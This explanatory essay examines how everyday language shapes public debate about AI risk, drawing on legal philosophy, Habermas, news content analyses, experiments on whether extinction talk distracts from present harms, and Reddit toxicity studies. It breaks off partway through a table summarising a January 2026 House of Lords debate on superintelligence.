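# Everyday language in public debate about AI risk: how it works, where it fails, and what diplomatic vocabularies can offer

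## Why is AI risk debated in everyday language?

Public debate about AI risk concerns the harms that artificial intelligence may cause and what governments, companies and citizens should do about them. These harms range from fraud and lost jobs to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. The participants include engineers, lawyers, officials, journalists, members of parliament and social media users. Most of them usually speak and write in everyday language, meaning language that any citizen can use and follow without special training.

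Much of this debate is deliberation, in which people exchange reasons in order to decide what to do. When a town debates a speed limit, everybody already knows what cars and collisions are and how to measure speed. Some AI harms have reached that stage (the European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024). For many others, people still have the more awkward task of debating an unwritten rule for an undefined harm.

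On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. (Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, though exact definitions differ.) They wanted to avoid building it in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. They wrote that society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But a citizen who wants to help decide must first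 settle what "control" means, including whether a government still has it if ministers can overrule an AI adviser but never do.

Altman and Brockman suggested a technical measure called perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, responded within the week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that the score does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on the score would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan added that laboratories could easily game the score, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Even if engineers fixed these problems and people could check whether a model had crossed a line, they would still have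 to decide where to draw it, and for that they would need words like "smart", "safe" and "control". The education blogger Stephen Downes used only everyday language when, commenting on *People must remain in control of the future*, he dismissed the proposal as a "way of saying there are no limits" (Downes, 2026).

"Perplexity" belongs to a technical vocabulary, a set of words whose meanings a group has fixed for a purpose. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to widen public deliberation, illustrates how such words arise. Anyone can ask "how quickly cracks grow in glass". In academic English this becomes "glass crack growth rate", a string of nouns that researchers can define once, abbreviate and put into an equation. Such terms let insiders communicate faster and more precisely, but outsiders struggle to follow them, and if outsiders join in using everyday language,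 insiders may not take their ideas seriously.

A frame is a way of selecting what matters in an issue, explaining it and judging it, rather than a set of words. Altman and Brockman describe three "lenses" on AI (commercial, national and human) that work as frames. When a company releases a stronger model ahead of schedule, one person may see healthy competition, another a lead over a foreign rival, and a third a machine that people may soon be unable to supervise. All three can describe the release in the same everyday sentences and understand each other, but still disagree about its significance.

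### Schmidt and Zhang's argument

Schmidt and Zhang (2025), in *A Frame for Communication Control*, explain why the debate about AI risk relies so heavily on everyday language, which they first defend and then criticize. Aernout Schmidt is an emeritus professor at Leiden University in the Netherlands, and Kunbei Zhang is an associate professor of law in Chongqing, China. Their immediate concern, narrower than AI risk as a whole, is that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now feed text into search results and social media, and that readers often cannot find out who is responsible for it. States respond to this in incompatible ways. A messaging service that meets China's demand for traceable users, as WeChat does, breaks the privacy rules that WhatsApp claims to follow. Schmidt and Zhang want a vocabulary that would let people on both sides at least describe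 the difference.

The case for everyday language starts from an acknowledged value judgement that rules should emerge from practice rather than be imposed from outside or above. On this view, the people a rule affects have to work it out in debate, and they include authorities, service providers, farmers, believers and artists. They need a language in which all of them can state an interest and offer a compromise. The specialist languages of law and computer science are unsuitable because most of these people speak neither. That leaves everyday language, which has the advantage that people already use it for this purpose on talk shows, in newsrooms, on social media and occasionally in parliaments, as well as inside the companies that build the models.

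The last step of this argument is a little too strong. People affected by a law commonly take part through delegates who speak the specialist language for them, as when a farmers' union hires a lawyer. But a delegate has to explain to the members what they are agreeing to, in words the members know. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, that rule-making has to use everyday language at some stage, but not necessarily at every stage.

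Schmidt and Zhang's second argument is about values. Choosing a rule means weighing public order, economic profit, human dignity and factual truth, which have no common scale. For example, a bill might require every AI-written message to carry a label naming the company responsible. The police could trace fraud more easily, and readers could check where a claim came from. But providers would have to pay for the system, and a dissident who relies on a chatbot to disguise their writing style might lose some protection. Because these gains and losses can't be added up, Schmidt and Zhang conclude that no formula can choose the rule and that people depend on "thinking and deliberating ourselves in everyday language".

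The first half of that conclusion holds up fairly well. A majority vote needs no common scale, and neither does a strict ranking in which order always beats profit, but someone still has to give reasons for the ranking or for who gets a vote. The second half does not follow from the lack of a common scale. Judges regularly weigh free speech against public order in legal vocabulary. The need for everyday language comes from the earlier premise about who must take part.

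### Habermas on ordinary language

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in March 2026, made a better case for everyday language than the observation that nothing else is left. Schmidt and Zhang cite him only in passing. His first book, published in 1962, was about the public sphere, the open discussion in which citizens form opinions on common affairs. *Habermas's Case for Democracy* traces this theme from that book to *Between Facts and Norms*, published thirty years later.

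In that later book Habermas describes modern societies as full of specialised systems, each with its own signals. Markets respond to prices and administrations to official decisions, so a harm that appears in neither may go unnoticed. Ordinary language is not specialised in this way. People use it to report facts, complain of injustice and describe how something felt, often all at once, and for Habermas this is why it can in principle express whatever the specialised languages can. For example, a nurse might learn that a hospital's triage software makes more mistakes with older patients. The nurse can discuss the statistician's finding, the hospital's legal duty and one particular patient in a single conversation that a neighbour can follow.

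It is harder to get a complaint from ordinary speech back to firms and ministries. A company does not change its software just because the nurse is right. For Habermas, law has to convert such complaints into a form that firms and ministries must heed. This idea belongs to what Habermas called a "communication theory of society", the part of his later work that Baxter examines in *System and Lifeworld in Habermas's Theory of Law*. Habermas's case for everyday language is therefore stronger than Schmidt and Zhang's, but it covers less. Debate about a new harm cannot finish in ordinary speech, but it has to start there, because only there can all the relevant considerations be discussed together.

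Habermas also held that a listener may demand that a speaker's claim be true, that the speaker mean it, and that it be right by the norms that apply. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) applies these demands to the argument that AI surpassing human intelligence could lead to extinction, and concludes that the argument fails all three. Its verdict on truth is open to doubt. It relies on a contested philosophical thesis, that intelligence is not a property of the brain's matter, and it is hard to see why that thesis would have to be false for a machine to do damage. The three demands are still useful because nobody needs training to make them. A newspaper reader can ask whether Altman and Brockman mean what they wrote, and can weigh any suspicion against their report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September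 2026 at "a real competitive cost".

### Where rules come from

Schmidt and Zhang support the premise that rules grow out of practice by appealing to a famous exchange in the *Harvard Law Review* between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. The exchange was partly about an everyday word in a rule. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear applications, such as ordinary cars, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. Schauer thinks the example almost certainly came from a 1931 case in which the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether the word "vehicle" in a statute on stolen vehicles covered an aeroplane, a machine newer than the word.

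Fuller disputed the idea that a word's core of settled meaning is enough to decide how a rule applies. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in a park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park excludes it without asking what the rule is for. That question is usually easy to answer for a park, since most people would mention quiet and safety. The purpose of a limit on superintelligence is itself in dispute, so a shared everyday word gives the parties less guidance than "vehicle" gives a park keeper.

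Hart and Fuller both trace rules to practice, but they disagree about whose practice counts and why it holds. Hart rested a legal system on "fundamental accepted rules specifying the essential lawmaking procedures", and Lovett (2019), in *In Defense of the Practice Theory*, defends Hart's view that a practice among legal officials makes law possible. Conklin, in *Lon Fuller's Phenomenology of Language*, reads Fuller as holding that the members of a group share meanings, drawn from memory and expectation, before anyone states a rule. Schmidt and Zhang, following Conklin, overstate the contrast when they say that for Hart rules exist before practice, while for Fuller they emerge from it.

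Schmidt and Zhang need Fuller's account of where law gets its force. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, Fuller argues that Hart should have conceded that the basic rules of lawmaking draw their force from general acceptance, which rests in the end on a perception that the rules are "right and necessary". According to Harmon, Fuller sees law as a reciprocal enterprise between the lawgiver and the governed. If that is correct, the governed have to be able to follow the reasons for a rule, which is a good argument for giving those reasons in words they understand. It is a weaker argument for having them write the rule, since drivers accept speed limits that engineers drafted.

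### Taboos, impasses, power plays and shouting matches

Schmidt and Zhang argue that everyday language is the shared medium of the debate, but then declare it unsuitable for that role. They write that it allows "taboos, impasses, power plays, and shouting matches", which distort or block communication. They do not define any of these four terms, so this section needs to.

A taboo is a subject or word that speakers can lose standing, funding or office for raising. For example, a young researcher who believes that AI could end in catastrophe might leave this out of a grant application for fear of looking like a crank. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, treats such failures to speak openly as a danger in themselves, and calls for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly to each other and to the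 public.

In an impasse, the parties keep talking but only repeat themselves, and no further reason moves them. Fuller describes one over the word "law". Some theorists insisted that law simply is the command of a sovereign, or the rules that judges lay down. When asked what purpose the definition served, they replied that it had none except to describe reality. When a critic said it didn't look like that, the answer was "Well, it does to me." Disputes over whether a chatbot is "really" intelligent often follow the same pattern.

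Someone who settles a discussion by means other than a better argument is making a power play. Westerstrand and colleagues, following Habermas, mention bargaining, hidden agendas and the use of authority over others. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), a report on OpenAI's policy ideas, contains a possible example. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of the ideas, such as auditing and incident reporting, but pointed to the lobbying that OpenAI executives lead through Leading the Future, a political committee that promotes industry-friendly policy. If money decides a question that the company has publicly offered for discussion, the discussion was for show. Calvin's remark gives some reason to suspect this but does not prove it.

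The shouting match is the most familiar of the four. At a public meeting, one speaker calls for a pause in AI training, a second calls the first a Luddite, the first calls the second a paid shill, and nobody returns to the pause. Schmidt and Zhang's closest example is odd. They contrast a 2025 essay by Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor on "end times fascism", which uses the phrase "unhinged traitors", with the measured prose of the constitutional lawyer Philip Bobbitt, and argue that each side would find the other's wording intolerable. That may be true, but Bobbitt cannot have been answering Klein and Taylor, because Schmidt and Zhang's reference list dates his article to 2024, before the start of the second Trump administration, whose conduct both texts supposedly describe.

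The claim that everyday language causes debates to break down rests on little evidence. Schmidt and Zhang assert it in one sentence that points to recent conflicts over territory, climate change, migration, genocide, pandemics and AI. They don't analyse transcripts or count breakdowns. Their case studies instead try out a framework that they hope to develop, with the help of language models, into a better vocabulary. They use Wikipedia to score thinkers from Confucius to the AI researcher Ian Goodfellow on four values, from one to three, and they agree that the method may seem "informal and imprecise". To blame the language, one would want to compare the same dispute in everyday words and in a technical vocabulary, and find fewer breakdowns with the technical one.

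Some of the examples above even count against the charge. Fuller's impasse arose among legal theorists over the central term in their own field. ARCHES raises concern about a silence among AI researchers, who use a technical vocabulary every day. People with opposed interests, or with something to lose by speaking, may get stuck in any language, and everyday language may look worst because most of the arguing happens in it.

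## What happens to the argument in the news and on social media?

Most citizens encounter the argument about AI risk by reading about it. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that about 10% of their stories between January 2025 and June 2026 touched on AI, against about 2% for climate change. A review of a phone with an AI camera would count towards that 10% as much as a report on mass unemployment. To learn how the news treats risk, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect a large sample of articles, sort them into fixed categories and count how many fall into each. Many now use a language model to sort the articles, after comparing its choices with those of human readers on a small part of the sample.

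### How often extinction comes up

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found 16,312 that reported some harm or danger and sorted these by type, allowing an article to count under more than one. About half (50.6%) dealt with societal risks such as job losses and election deception, and 32.9% with legal matters and rights, mainly privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, which here included loss of control over AI as well as extinction, came up in 7.2%, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all those gathered.

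The figures are rough. GPT-4o's classifications of harms often differed from those of the human readers, and the researchers reported only six of their twelve categories because the model missed too many cases in the others. They also couldn't retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls and dead links. The count gives front-page articles no extra weight. Still, the errors would have to be enormous for extinction to have appeared in as many articles as jobs and elections. A more serious limitation is that the sample ends two years before the heads of OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence, and coverage may have changed since.

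How large the topic appears also depends on how researchers define their categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examined 12,385 articles from six countries, using seven risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists. The category for safety, failures and limitations of AI systems appeared in 20.0% of the American articles, but it includes both AI annihilating humankind and chatbots with guardrails that are easy to break. Right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm and annihilation and left-leaning ones on the guardrails, so their readers could all read a good deal about "AI safety" but learn about different dangers.

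Coverage of discrimination split similarly, appearing in 36.1% of the articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Typical complaints in right-leaning outlets were that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. In left-leaning outlets, they were that mortgage algorithms turned down applicants of colour, or that police had arrested Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false face-recognition match. A conservative and a progressive could agree that AI bias is a serious risk, then find that they want different things from a rule to address it. Allaham and colleagues had only about 460 articles from right-leaning outlets, so the percentages are less certain than the contrast in subject matter.

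### Hype or alarm?

Critics accuse journalists of opposite faults. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reporters tend to follow industry sources and repeat their claims about what AI can do. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a writer who had studied the backlash against social media finds the panic about AI far more extreme. One journalist interviewed for the piece explained that people see AI, unlike most transformative technologies, as a possible threat to human existence.

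Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested whether alarm in the news reflects AI at all. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals, about risk, harm or the need for regulation, were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. But North American journalists wrote more negatively in general. Their articles about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 40.8% for articles that mentioned AI only in passing or matched the search by accident. Once Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points.

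That adjustment probably goes too far. Stories that warn about AI usually have a negative tone, so removing the effect of tone also removes some of the caution the study was meant to measure. The plain comparison, in which North American newspapers wrote about AI less negatively than about other matters, is more convincing. The comparison with China is less reliable because English-language outlets there write largely for foreigners.

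Other samples lean towards optimism. In the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), human coders judged 47% of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies to be positive. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,773 items about language models in health, drawn from news articles, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The tone was mostly positive and grew more so between December 2022 and December 2024. When the items mentioned risk, it was usually the risk of wrong or unreliable information. They rarely explained that such errors occur because a language model generates new text rather than looking up an answer. Posts on TikTok and Reddit discussed risks less than the professional outlets did, although they discussed mental health more, where a bad answer can do serious damage.

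Tone also depends on whom reporters quote. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, reports a generally cautious tone and more attention to current effects than to speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. These findings support part of the Reuters Institute's complaint, but not the idea that hype dominates these papers. Overall, tone varies with region, subject and source, and readers cannot infer from it how dangerous AI is.

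News coverage can also affect what readers believe they can still decide. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found fascination mixed with uncertainty, and a recurring discourse of "open-ended technological inevitability". If readers believe the technology is coming whatever anyone does, they can discuss how to adapt to it but have little reason to discuss whether to build it. They also have little reason to debate a limit on superintelligence, because that debate assumes somebody could stop at the limit.

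### Four narratives and three debates

Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist at the University of Zurich, and four colleagues proposed in October 2024 that most public talk about generative AI follows one of four narratives. The Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary by one co-author's university, sets them out:

- The existential risk narrative warns that future systems could escape human control, with catastrophe or extinction as a possible result.
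- The effective accelerationist narrative calls for rapid development, on the grounds that AI will solve global problems and that its risks are minimal.
- The immediate risks narrative puts present harms first, such as deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access.
- The balanced risks narrative asks for governance that deals with both existential and immediate risks.

All four are frames in the sense used earlier. Gilardi and colleagues also found that 46% of news articles about generative AI were negative, and warned that a dominant narrative can skew research priorities and policy agendas. One weakness of the list of frames is that "balanced" is a compliment as well as a description, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is baseless will not agree that giving it half the agenda is balanced.

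Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, identified topics without starting from a list of narratives. They collected 371,312 newspaper articles published from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. A program represented each word as a point in a many-dimensional space, with words used in similar contexts close together, and then searched for clusters. The researchers discussed the resulting topics with 44 people who work in AI, in 57 interviews held in 2021 and 2023. In the Twitter posts, the words nearest to the topic they labelled "existential risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", which suggests that people wrote about utopia and extinction in similar contexts.

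They describe three debates rather than four stories. People argue about method (whether engineers should write rules into a system or let it learn from data), about mind (whether AI is a tool or something like a coworker) and about morality (above all, whether to slow development down or speed it up). Disagreement about mind can stall the debate about morality. One interviewee had sat on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. Some members were frustrated that they could not make the AI itself a moral agent, while he thought responsibility lay with whoever gave the orders.

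When the interviewees took up moral questions, they tended to stress either benefits or risks, rarely both. Some declined to listen at all, including one who said of hearing "catastrophic" or other big words, "I switch off completely." The interviewees came from LinkedIn events and are not a representative sample, but AI is their daily work, and they tended to be one-sided despite their technical vocabulary.

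Anthis and colleagues also explain how a warning can turn into an advertisement. Someone argues that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As the message spreads, the call for regulation gets lost, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Their main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, whom Sam Altman has described as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They present this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure how often it happens. If they are right, the trouble is that people act on "superintelligence is coming" in opposite ways, even though they all understand it.

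### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risks in public, quotes and disputes the editorial, but many others have made the same criticism. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) called stories about superintelligence important but thought they might distract from pressing issues. *WHO and artificial intelligence* lists such distraction as a standing criticism of narratives about superhuman machines. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that a committee of the British House of Lords also warned lawmakers against this distraction,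 although the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

The charge of distraction covers several kinds of attention, and only some of them force a choice between risks. A reader can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but the hours a parliamentary committee spends on extinction are not available for face recognition, and a foundation cannot award the same money to work on both.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part about readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms, another about benefits,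 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated outcomes of AI, including existential and immediate harms. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the charge is true of readers, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. The table shows how much these headlines changed the ratings. The P value in the last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. A value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant.

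| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
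| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not reduce belief in immediate harms, and in the first experiment they increased it. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The only result that looks like distraction is the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which just misses statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, although that was not an exact repetition, because participants rated all the statements instead of one randomly chosen statement of each kind. A small distracting effect on perceived impact therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

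Hoes and Gilardi had people read five headlines once, which is a poor approximation of years of coverage. Their rating scales also let people rate every risk highly. Some participants ranked the risks, which is closer to a forced choice, but the article concentrates on the ratings. More importantly, the participants were members of the public, who do not assign reporters, schedule hearings or award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that individuals are simply distracted, and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

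There is some indirect evidence about journalists. Societal risks appeared in half of the articles about AI's harms and existential risk in 7%, which would be surprising if extinction had displaced present harms from the news. But an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in which extinction dominated, and no count can show which stories editors would otherwise have run. Testing the charge for lawmakers would require records of hearings, staff time and budgets before and after a prominent warning. The charge is therefore doubtful for readers, weakly supported for newspapers and, without such records, untested here for legislatures.

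### The three camps and their labels

In *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat read 31 widely discussed texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They attributed 13 to "enthusiasts", 10 to "catastrophists" and 5 to critics who oppose both and point to the effects of existing systems. The other three presented several views. The groups correspond roughly to people who want faster development, people concerned with extinction and people concerned with present harms. The researchers admit that these divisions are artificial, and few people call themselves "catastrophists".

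The camps' names for one another are ruder. Those who want faster development call people who warn of extinction "doomers" and people who want to slow down "Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. People concerned with present harms may dismiss talk of extinction as "fearmongering" or as hype that helps sell the product. Critics quoted in *The Washington Post* in 2023 said such talk sounded "closer to a religion than research". Opponents of AI call its promoters "AI bros".

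Each of these words replaces a claim about AI with a claim about the speaker. "Luddite" implies ignorance, and "AI bro" implies greed or immaturity. "Fearmongering" implies that the speaker does not mean what they say. Habermas thought a listener was entitled to ask whether a speaker is sincere, but people who use this label declare the speaker insincere without asking.

"Doomer" is often inaccurate as well. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who agrees with that figure thinks humanity will very probably survive, but may still want a law, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. The label makes this position hard to state because it implies that everyone who mentions extinction expects it.

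### From argument to shouting match

The best recent measurements of hostility come from Reddit. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 subreddits, as the site's communities are called, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one were what they call polarised communities, which exist to support AI, oppose it or argue about it. The other four, such as r/ChatGPT and r/singularity, discuss AI in general. After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers had a language model mark each of the remaining 335,000 or so as toxic or not. They defined a toxic post as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it was likely to make a reader leave the discussion.

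They found that 30.0% of posts in the polarised communities were toxic, against 4.4% in the general ones. On a test sample, human readers agreed with 73% of the model's toxic labels, but the difference remained after correcting for the model's errors. In the general communities, about two thirds of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. One pro-AI post called opponents "clueless fools", and an anti-AI post called enthusiasts "disgusting ableists".

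All 25 communities are on Reddit, with the same voting buttons, and all of them discuss AI, so neither the platform nor the subject is enough to produce a hostility rate of 30%. Hostility is more common in communities that exist for the sake of the conflict. The data cannot show whether these communities make people angry or attract people who already are.

Much of this would probably happen with any divisive subject. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers found distinct norms of toxicity in individual political subreddits, and the AI communities vary just as widely. They did not apply the same measure to communities that argue about, say, abortion or gun control, so their study cannot show whether AI makes people unusually hostile. News about AI did not seem to make discussions more toxic. When OpenAI released an image generator in March 2025 and users shared huge numbers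 of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts in polarised communities rose by 141%, but the share of toxic posts hardly changed.

Some features do seem particular to AI. The target can be the AI systems themselves. In r/clankers, a subreddit named after a slur for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked them. The conflict also involves people's own work, which companies may have used to train the models. Members of these communities discuss tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, which alter an image so that a model learns the wrong thing from it. Yet within a given subreddit, people who posted about such countermeasures were less likely than others to post toxic content, which suggests that the toxicity and the practical resistance come at least partly from different people.

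Moderators and users also reduce contact between the camps on purpose. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did so were down. Three years later a member of a pro-AI subreddit asked why it did not use a bot to ban members of anti-AI ones. In the two communities where both sides post, the toxic share was 24.7%, compared with 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI communities. The difference is not statistically significant, so it does not show that contact makes people politer, but it also gives no support to the view that contact makes them ruder.

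Together with Anthis and colleagues' account of simplified messages, this suggests how an exchange can deteriorate. Suppose a researcher posts that AI may escape human control and that governments should therefore license the largest training runs. An enthusiast shares only the first half, as proof that the technology is powerful. An illustrator who has lost commissions sees this version and replies that the claim is marketing. A third person calls the illustrator a Luddite, the illustrator's friends reply with insults, and a moderator bans whichever side is in the minority. Everyone understood the words, but nobody discussed the licensing proposal.

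The Reddit study supports only some of these steps. Zhang and colleagues analysed opening posts but not the comments, where people answer one another. Most of their material concerns AI art and other generated content, not extinction. The subreddit r/AIDangers, whose name suggests wider worries, supplied under 4% of their anti-AI posts. To find out how often the camps talk to each other, researchers could borrow the methods of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). That study treats two researchers as linked if they have written a paper together. It measures what share of the links stay within one field, how many steps separate people in different fields, and how far the connections depend on a few go-betweens. Replies between users could replace shared papers as the links.

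### What the camps have in common

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues found that enthusiasts and catastrophists, whatever they call each other, often rely on the same assumptions. Bill Gates wrote hopefully of a machine that could do everything a human brain can, without practical limits on memory or speed. Yoshua Bengio and other computer scientists who warn about AI also compare it with people, and stress that it can act faster and exist in millions of copies. Both sides thus assume that human and artificial intelligence can be measured against each other, which many critics reject. On this point, people who fear advanced AI agree more with those who want to build it quickly than with those who worry about its present harms.

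People concerned with extinction and people concerned with present harms overlap elsewhere. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general claim in its title and cites Hoes and Gilardi. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) supports the claim by arguing that systems that already exist, or soon will, could affect existential risks from other sources, without any superintelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of Gilardi's co-authors, goes further and argues that lesser harms could accumulate until society collapses, as Jedlička summarises in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). On this account, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights would each weaken the institutions that might have contained the others, so work on deepfakes is also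 work on existential risk.

Jedlička doubts that the decline would go so smoothly. People would notice it, disagree about its causes, form coalitions and fight back, and their resistance could change the outcome. The argument is theoretical, not based on measurements, but it implies that the quarrel between the camps is part of the risk, because rival interpretations of AI can become political movements before anyone knows which is correct.

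Even if the camps agreed that both kinds of harm are real, they would still have to decide which to deal with first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to ranking extinction highest because wealthy parties in the global North do the ranking, while people elsewhere, as in Kenya, already live with the damage from disinformation. Someone can accept every link in Kasirzadeh's chain and still ask why money should go to the last link before the first. The camps could argue about these priorities without labelling each other.

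## What happens when a parliament debates a risk nobody has defined?

Members of parliament discuss AI risk in much the same everyday language as journalists and Reddit users, but under rules about who may speak, for how long and in what tone. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, debated superintelligent AI for about an hour. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing it. Ten peers, including Hunt, gave speeches and a minister replied, nearly all in language a newspaper reader could have followed.

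### Ten speeches about one word

The table follows the transcript in Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. It lists the peers in the order in which they spoke, with what each took superintelligence to be and what each asked for. (Crossbenchers belong to no party.)

| Speaker | What superintelligence is | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lord Hunt (Labour) | No definition of his own; quoted the head of Anthropic on AI "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner" | A moratorium and an international agreement |
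| Baroness Neville-Jones (Conservative) | No definition; the issue was keeping control | A dialogue led by British research institutes; companies to report their work on AI and submit to audit |
| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | AI "far superior to the best human brains" | A moratorium and binding international regulation |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbencher) | The top level of a five-level scale, at which AI outperforms all humans | An ethics commission and a consultation on regulating general AI; no moratorium |
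| The Bishop of Hereford | Thinking much better than people can; the danger lies in a machine that sets its own goals | An international moratorium |
| Lord Stevenson (Labour) | No definition; a later stage of AI that will overstretch regulators | No suppression of superintelligence; a new regulatory structure |
| Baroness Foster (non-affiliated) | Systems that could outsmart experts and endanger national security | Official recognition of the extinction risk; an international prohibition |
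| Lord Patel (crossbencher) | AI that thinks by itself, most dangerous if it is "recursive" | Measured regulation in co-operation with other countries; no moratorium |
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | AI that surpasses human intelligence "across all domains" | Rules on development as well as use; a prohibition until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public supports it |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | No definition; a prize that goes to whoever gets there first | Heavy investment in testing and kill switches; no one-sided moratorium |

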